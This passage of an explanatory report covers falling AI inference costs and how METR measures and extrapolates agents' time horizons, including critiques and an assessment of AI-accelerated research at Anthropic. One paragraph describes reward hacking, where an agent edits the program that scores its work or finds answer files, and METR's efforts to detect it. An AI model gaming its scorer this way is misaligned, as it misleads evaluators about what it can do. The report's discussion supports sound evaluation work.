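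He also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord's slopes are based on only a few data points. Better training methods could also change those slopes. In one experiment that Denain cites, a newer form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the experiment used much less computing power than OpenAI did.

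Denain concedes that the fall in cost may slow down, and that benchmarks may exaggerate how quickly real work gets cheaper, because small, heavily distilled models have limits. He gives less weight to Epoch AI's own 2025 price study because it left out reasoning models and was probably more exposed than usual to developers training models for the tests.

*The Price of Progress* supports a weaker version of Ord's claim about where the gains came from. When the researchers held the cost of running the test fixed, progress among frontier models was about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but only about 15% slower on the mock AIME, where Ord attributes 92% of one model's gain to longer answers. Ord compares one pair of models, while the MIT team follows the whole frontier for 20 months. Over that longer period, most of the progress in mathematics didn't require customers to spend more.

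Ord and Denain are largely describing different customers. Someone who always wants the newest ability keeps paying the high initial cost, as Ord says, while someone with a fixed job can wait for the price to fall. If prices keep falling, Denain has the better argument about whether any particular job stays expensive.

### What 2026 prices add

The best evidence that the price decline might be slowing comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability score estimated from 64 benchmarks, then used a regression to estimate the average price of a constant level of ability in each month. That price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: about 10% to 59%), but it didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

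This doesn't directly contradict a 5- to 10-fold decline. Zhu averages over the whole market, including expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid, while the estimates of a faster decline track the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu also uses list prices per token, which leave out the discounts for cached input that matter a great deal when running agents.

The result also gives some support to Denain's worry about benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the ability scale showed signs that newer models may have trained on the questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but with two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it removed roughly half of the measured improvement in ability and made the price decline much slower. With the third, the change was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

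The evidence on cost per task is more limited. Zhu finds no clear decline, but had token counts from only one point in summer 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman (2026), who estimate that the lowest cost of completing a task, across models and reasoning settings, has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. Zhu's data can't be used to test that estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

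Prices fell sharply in the autumn, after Zhu's data end. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at about a sixth of the cost per task. Annualising that drop would repeat the mistake behind the 900-fold figure, since one release can cause a large drop that isn't repeated for years. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score on the index, is still expensive to run, though slightly lower scores are getting much cheaper to reach.

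How long a buyer has to wait depends on how fast prices fall. Suppose the first model that can do a job costs ten times what the job is worth. The price would fall to the job's value in about 11 months if it dropped 13-fold a year, 17 months if it dropped fivefold a year, and four and a half years at Zhu's market-wide rate. The wait would also grow if new abilities became more expensive at launch relative to the value of the work they can do. If that ratio tripled each year while prices fell fivefold a year, each year's new abilities would take about eight months longer to become worth buying than the previous year's.

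## What the time horizon measures

An agent saves money only on jobs it can finish often enough, so a buyer needs to know which jobs those are. METR introduced one way to measure this, the 50% time horizon, in March 2025. If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours, it should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR wanted a scale that would stay useful as models improved. A typical benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, and within a few years the best models get nearly everything right. In an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher Rein says that people could then compare an easy old test with a hard new one only by feel. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so tasks of a few seconds and tasks of a whole day fit on the same scale.

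### The tasks

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three sources. METR wrote 66 very short ones, called software atomic actions (SWAA), that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick out which of four files is a shell script. METR needed tasks this easy to measure early models like GPT-2.

Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take from a minute to 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out a data-conversion rule from examples and writing a script that applies it takes almost an hour. The last seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each. METR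 has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

METR concentrates on software partly because its main concerns about dangerous AI involve programming, hacking and AI research. Software tasks are also easier to grade, because a program can check whether code works but can't easily judge a short story.

### Timing people

METR timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks, using a web app that could time them accurately. The study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR had no usable human time for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated one for each.

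The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people succeed in 30 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 76 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 110 minutes. METR uses the geometric mean because some people take several times as long as others, and one slow person would otherwise dominate the result.

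Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR found that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, or gave up for a task where they expected to earn more. But leaving out failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because the average includes only people who found them manageable.

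METR also calculated a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, although it was paying them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this horizon artificially low because of the people who gave up early.

RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed length of eight hours, the time people had to get the best score they could. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

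### From test runs to a curve

In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each run as a pass or a fail. METR then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The graph of p against the logarithm of t is an S-shaped logistic curve.

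METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. It weights each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, so four similar tasks together count as much as two unrelated ones.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p, as METR (2026) sets out in a March analysis of its modelling choices:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

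### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts five unrelated tasks eight times each.

| Human time | Runs passed | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 of 8 | 100% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 6 of 8 | 75% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 8 | 25% | 17% |
| 16 hours | 0 of 8 | 0% | 4% |

The best fit is h = 60 minutes and β = 1.15, so the 50% horizon is one hour. At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure, so (60/t)^1.15 = 4. Then 60/t is about 3.3, which makes the 80% horizon about 18 minutes.

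The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. Cutting a task from an hour to half an hour raises this agent's chance of success only from 50% to 69%. An agent whose success declined more steeply, passing 8, 7, 4, 1 and 0 runs, would have the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

Real agents tend to have flatter curves than either of these. The original study found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.81, which would give GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

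The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect the prediction for short ones. If the agent in the table also passed two of its 16-hour runs, its 50% horizon would rise to 90 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall from 18 minutes to 14. The agent would look less reliable on short tasks even though it had done no worse on them. A single failure on the 4-minute task, with everything else as in the table, would lower the 80% horizon to 11 minutes.

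This happens with real models too. In a March analysis, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell because the extra successes made the curve steeper, and the suite had too few very long tasks to constrain the curve at that end.

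### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would take, not the time an agent works unattended, so a fast agent and a slow one can have the same horizon. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, mostly because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an agent can do. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models process screen images poorly. Even within software, doubling the horizon doesn't double the work an agent takes over. An agent that needs help half as often probably fails in more complicated ways, so a person takes longer to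 fix each failure.

METR wants the time horizon to leave out expertise as far as possible, according to Rein, though people sometimes read it as a measure of an agent's expertise. Filan points out that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may need no longer than someone multiplying two-digit numbers, although far fewer people can do it. Rein says models were already answering questions that only specialists could answer while failing at ordinary jobs with many steps, and he thinks human time comes closer to measuring the number of steps.

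The 50% is easy to misread because it averages over tasks an agent always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks where its results vary. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, each group made up about a third.

The difference affects how much it helps to rerun the agent after a failure. If the agent had an even chance on every task, two attempts would solve 75% of tasks and five would solve 97%. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the mixed third, two attempts would solve 58%, and more attempts would not raise that much beyond 67%. But a user who learns which tasks the agent always completes can hand those over with much more confidence than "50%" suggests.

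### Hard cases

METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do the problems at once. It treats searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts the same way. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

Many real projects fall between these examples. Translating 100 program files into another programming language, at two hours per file, is mostly a two-hour task repeated, but it becomes a longer task where the files depend on each other. Even a project that splits into separate parts can be hard to finish without mistakes. An agent that gets each of ten parts right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time, unless someone checks the parts and has the bad ones redone.

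A task can also take a long time only because the person doing it is new to the work. METR gave outside contractors and three AI models several real issues from one of its own code repositories. One issue took a maintainer who knew the code 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Across the four issues with times for both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The maintainers could add simple comments to ten files in under five minutes, but a contractor needed 93 minutes. None of the three models managed it in about 30 runs. The best of them, o1, had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, so these failures would be surprising on a five-minute task but much less surprising on a 93-minute one.

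METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. If the ratios from this experiment held generally, an agent that did such a task would save an experienced maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes. The experiment is far too small to establish that, but it shows why an employer can't just multiply an agent's horizon by a senior engineer's hourly wage.

Work that can't be checked automatically is the hardest to fit into the measure. In principle, a person can grade it. METR's maintainers graded the solutions to those repository issues by hand, as they would a colleague's code, and their grades largely agreed, with correlations of 88 to 91%. Contractors' grades had correlations of only 50 to 60%, so the grading needs people who know the code. Lee notes that in many workplaces even the people involved may disagree about whether a job was done well.

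METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes some work of this kind. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on automatically scored tasks is a poor guide to how well models do work like this, however long it takes a person.

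### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the data on human completion times are too weak to support the chart. The HCAST team recruited its 140 engineers mainly through METR employees' professional contacts, and Witkin calculates that there were only about three successful attempts per task. He thinks nobody can generalise from such a small, connected group to software engineers as a whole. Paying people $50 to $100 an hour also gave them a reason to work slowly.

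Bonuses weaken the point about pay. The fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time everyone took. Someone who came first in half the average time lost half the average pay but received a bonus worth twice that amount. Slower people with no chance of the bonus still had a reason to take their time.

Rein says METR wanted to time people who would plausibly do such tasks at work, because times from random members of the public wouldn't mean much. The sample is still not large, and METR agrees that the times are noisy. In its March analysis, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

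METR mainly defends the measure by arguing that the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If everyone it timed took twice as long as a typical engineer, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. Random errors tend to cancel out over tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000.

Errors that grow with task length are more troublesome, because they would change the growth rate. Most of the longest tasks have no recorded human times, and in its January note METR relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that bad estimates of those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, adds that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours that year, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks.

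Witkin also objects that the tasks are artificial. METR makes much the same point in its paper, noting that the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and carry only a small penalty for most mistakes. To see how much this matters, METR gave the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with a point for each realistic complication, such as a mistake that can't be undone. The average score was 3.2. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

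Witkin thinks METR should have led with the messier half of the tasks, on which, he says, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. That can't be true of tasks of every length, because METR reports that success on messier tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. The 30% limit probably applies only to longer tasks. METR replies that models improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half. This evidence is useful but limited, because no task scored above 8 for messiness, and METR puts writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15.

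Witkin's last objection is that the answers may have been in the models' training data. He reports that about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR has since recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks that it has made public itself. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than about 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes that drop mainly to Opus 4.6's strong results on the five public RE-Bench tasks. Those results seemed legitimate, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. The recalculation may not fully address Witkin's objection, because his count seems to include tasks whose solutions other people have published.

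GPT-2's 50% horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold difference, and none of these problems could plausibly account for more than a small part of it. Witkin therefore goes too far when he says, in the comments under his article in Transformer, that readers should not change their views at all because of the chart. But the problems do make it unwise to draw strong conclusions from one model's horizon, or from a change over a few months.

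### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart, with a 50% horizon of around 16 hours. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that a 50% success rate is arbitrary and much too low. He argued that generative AI's main weakness is unreliability, and that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it. He also argued that METR's tasks were still hard enough for Mythos, since it had plenty of room to improve at success rates of 80% or 95%.

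METR agrees with much of this. In its January note, it says that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, and that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. A 50% success rate can still save money where checking is cheap, as in the earlier example of the four-hour programming job, but it would be unacceptable for payments that nobody reviews.

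METR says reliability has been improving at about the same pace as task length. In the original study, 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has no measurements to confirm this.

Marcus is right that a success threshold above 50% would leave more room on the existing tasks, but the results would depend more on how METR drew the curve. Several reasonable ways of drawing it gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, whereas the 80% horizons differed by a factor of two.

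### Why nobody reports a 99% horizon

Applying the formula to GPT-5's two published horizons gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. That number is almost meaningless, since it depends on the shape of the curve far from the points where METR measured GPT-5's success. The only tasks of that length in METR's suite are one-step questions.

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take many more tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing 30 different tasks without a mistake, but one that fails 5% of the time still has a 21% chance. With 300 tasks, the first would fail about 3 and the second about 15, which is enough to tell them apart. METR estimates in its January note that each range of task lengths would need around 300 tasks, and that they would have to be very varied, because a narrow set could miss the kind of problem that makes the agent fail in practice.

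The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them had a wrong reference answer or a broken scoring program, a flawless agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The same faults would hardly affect its 50% horizon.

People might not do very well on such a test either. METR's March analysis mentions research suggesting that humans fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. A 99% success rate is therefore close to the limit of human reliability on the easiest work. A fair comparison would have to measure people's mistakes as carefully as the agent's.

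## How fast time horizons are growing

METR's original study found that the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's later estimates show faster growth. In January 2026 it put the doubling time at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The November 20 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which adds much longer tasks, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year.

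Models seem to have started improving faster. But the doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses and where it starts the trend line, and METR has changed both between estimates.

### The January 2026 revision

In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could pass without doing the intended work. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

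| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figure since 2019 hardly moved, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. (METR calls 196 days seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.)

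The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR also moved its tests to different software, but that made little difference. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

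The starting date matters even more. The original GPT-4, its November 2023 version and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) all had horizons of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, according to Lee. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the year when horizons were flat but includes the jump to o1, so it is bound to be steeper than one that starts in 2023. Someone who picks the starting date after looking at the chart can get a doubling time of either three months or more than four months.

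### From GPT-4 to Mythos

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
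| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | around 16 hours | at the limit of the suite |

All of these figures come from the 228-task suite. Those for models up to Opus 4.5 are from January, before a correction by METR lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released 35 months later. That is a factor of about 206, or 7.7 doublings, one every 4.6 months. The doubling time would be 5.4 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and 3.5 months if it were at the top. A fivefold error in the horizon would therefore cause a much smaller error in the doubling time, which supports METR's argument that the growth rate is more reliable than any one model's result. This calculation covers only random error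 in Opus 4.6's horizon, not errors that grow with task length.

### Why Opus 4.6 went from 14.5 hours to 12

METR first gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours. On March 3 it corrected this to just under 12 hours, without running any new tests. The mistake was in how it had drawn the curves. METR had been choosing each curve to maximise

10 × (agreement with the test results) − β²,

where β is the steepness of the curve. Statisticians often add a penalty like β² to prevent extreme fits when they have little data. Here it made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest tasks, and a flatter curve takes longer to get there. Removing the penalty moved that point back. For weak models the penalty had tended to make horizons too short, so it had also exaggerated growth a little. Using 14.5 hours instead of 12 in the calculation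 above would give a doubling time of 4.4 months instead of 4.6.

METR calculates the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours by resampling. It randomly draws groups of similar tasks from its suite, then tasks from those groups, then attempts at those tasks, and fits a new curve to the result. It repeats this process many times. The horizon is short when a sample includes several of the few long tasks that Opus 4.6 fails. If most of those tasks are missing, the curve barely drops within the range of the suite and crosses 50% beyond the longest task. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation.

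Cotra points out that, of the 19 tasks rated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In May, when METR added the early version of Mythos to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using. An estimate of 40 hours would have depended almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, because METR had no tasks that long.

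This also made forecasts hard to check. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But even the 24-hour prediction was above what the suite could measure reliably.

### Other sources of error

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The suite has about 80 groups of similar tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours, so a few unusual tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. METR's uncertainty intervals account for this and often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

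The length of most of the longest tasks is also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. Errors in those estimates tend to make the tasks at the top of the range look longer than they are. If many tasks really take about eight hours and the estimates are often off by a factor of two or three, many of the tasks labelled "20 hours" will be eight-hour tasks that were overestimated. A model that passes them will then appear stronger than it is.

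METR tested for this by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, so large overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths can't explain most of Opus 4.6's result. Overestimates of shorter tasks could still matter, since a task rated at six hours may really take two.

The November suite has not removed this problem. According to Newsroom America, it includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR has paid, one attempt at a 100-hour task would cost $5,000 to $10,000. About half of the attempts at METR's earlier long tasks failed.

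Time horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve, as METR's alternative fits for Opus 4.6 showed. When METR tested how well each type of curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, the best was a version of its usual curve with the same steepness for every model. This suggests that METR doesn't have enough data to estimate steepness separately for each model.

The 50% and 80% horizons used to grow together, but for some recent models the 50% horizon has grown more. In METR's first published results for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about an hour, a fourteenth of the 50% horizon, compared with about a sixth for GPT-4. If all the curves really have the same steepness, the ratio between the two horizons can't change, and the apparent change is noise. But the change could be real, because reinforcement learning may be making models better at long tasks without reducing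 their careless mistakes on short ones.

Reward hacking can raise a horizon directly. An agent might change the program that scores its work, or find a file with the expected answers. METR searches the records of its test runs for signs of this, using language models, keywords and human readers. Several people then review each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score. A missed hack on a long task can raise the horizon a lot. In the earlier five-task example, two extra passes at 16 hours raised it by half.

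### A steady trend, a break or continuing acceleration

METR argues that growth has been steadily exponential because one straight line on a logarithmic chart fits the data since 2019 well. A linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic trend, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, both fitted much worse on models released up to March 2025. METR has seen no slowing that would justify an S-shaped trend. But the straight line fits slightly less well with the tasks METR introduced in January, and most of the evidence for faster growth comes from models released after METR compared these trends.

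*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that growth sped up in 2024. It estimates that horizons have recently doubled about every 3.5 months, a rate between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The likely cause is a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which developers can't sustain for long, as Ord also argued. The post therefore expects a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. One reader thought the 80% horizons had already returned to their old growth rate after o3.

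METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is almost the same as the post's figure for 2024 and 2025. The predicted slowdown either hadn't begun or was too small to show in the overall trend.

Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The table compares three steady trends with one in which the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each later doubling is 10% shorter than the last. All start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

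| Growth after February 2026 | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 40 hours | 130 hours |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 80 hours | 580 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 120 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Doubling in 4.3 months, then 10% faster each time | 100 hours | 2,600 hours |

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. After one year, the accelerating trend is still between the two faster steady ones, and METR's intervals are too wide to tell the three apart. After two years, the differences are enormous. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings take only 4.3 / 0.1 = 43 months, when the formula gives an infinite horizon. Taken literally, this would mean an agent that succeeds at least 50% of the time on tasks of any length.

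Fithian found that going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks is harder than going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If so, models whose time horizons grow at a constant exponential rate through that range are improving faster than the growth rate suggests.

The evidence through late 2026 best fits a speedup around 2024 followed by growth at a roughly steady rate. The case for continuing acceleration depends mostly on data from inside AI companies, not on METR's public chart.

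### Checks against other measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which depends less on METR's choice of tasks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. This is probably the best independent support for a break in the trend, although both measures lean toward problems that a program can score.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the gain has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4.

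Those numbers are very close to METR's, partly because the five-point rule comes from the models on METR's chart. For those models, the rule would roughly reproduce METR's trend whatever caused it. It is more informative that the index has kept rising at a similar pace since then. The difference between 14 and 16.4 may not reflect a speed-up, since OpenAI and Epoch AI use different versions of the index and cover different periods.

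The index also helps to judge individual models. Mythos's 16-hour horizon caused alarm, but Marcus points out that the model was not far above the trend on Epoch's index. Estimating a horizon from an index score is riskier. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, well beyond anything METR's older suite could confirm.

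METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, at rates similar to those for software, but it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If a field's horizon is 64 times shorter than software's and grows at the same rate, that field is six doublings behind. This is a lag of about two years if horizons double every four months, or three and a half years if they double every seven.

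### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public models show what companies could build some time earlier. Four METR researchers had access to newer information during their 11 weeks at Anthropic. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Infobae reported that the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate has a wider range, from 1.3 to 3. If a fixed number of index points still corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, the faster growth would cut Anthropic's doubling time almost in half.

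Data on unreleased models affected this result. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, had given a speed-up of 1.7. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

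METR acknowledges that the index covers work that is easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Naam adds that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company that catches up with the frontier has to improve faster than the frontier, even if the frontier itself isn't speeding up.

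### AI or money as the cause

METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it calls this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the cause. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely makes important contributions alone. In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave those answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because the company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as each person does.

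According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. A company with a larger budget can hire more researchers and run more experiments, and both could speed up progress even if its models didn't help.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a related argument with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

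software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them more chips. If labour and computing power for experiments each become 1.9 times as large as they would have been on the old trend, progress is also 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 1.42 times as fast, which accounts for 47% of the increase. The extra computing power alone would account for 37%, and the remaining 16% comes from combining the two.

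Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below half. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's statement about computing power, because METR was referring to training and Tadepalli to experiments. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause.

The public report omits evidence that could settle much of this. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists Anthropic's redactions, which include how much progress came from computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that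 the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, each generation should arrive faster than the last, and time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted report, argues that a naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

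If spending explains much of the acceleration, the feedback is weaker. Anthropic would have to keep increasing its budget at the same unusual rate to maintain the pace, and it has a limited number of chips to move from other uses to experiments.

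## How agents compare with experts given more time or money

A time horizon doesn't show how much an agent or an expert would gain from more time or money. An agent may improve a program quickly for an hour and then get stuck, while an expert who spent that hour reading the code may still be finding improvements two days later. Which one does better depends on when the comparison stops. A fuller comparison needs to plot both the agent's and the expert's scores against time or spending.

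### RE-Bench

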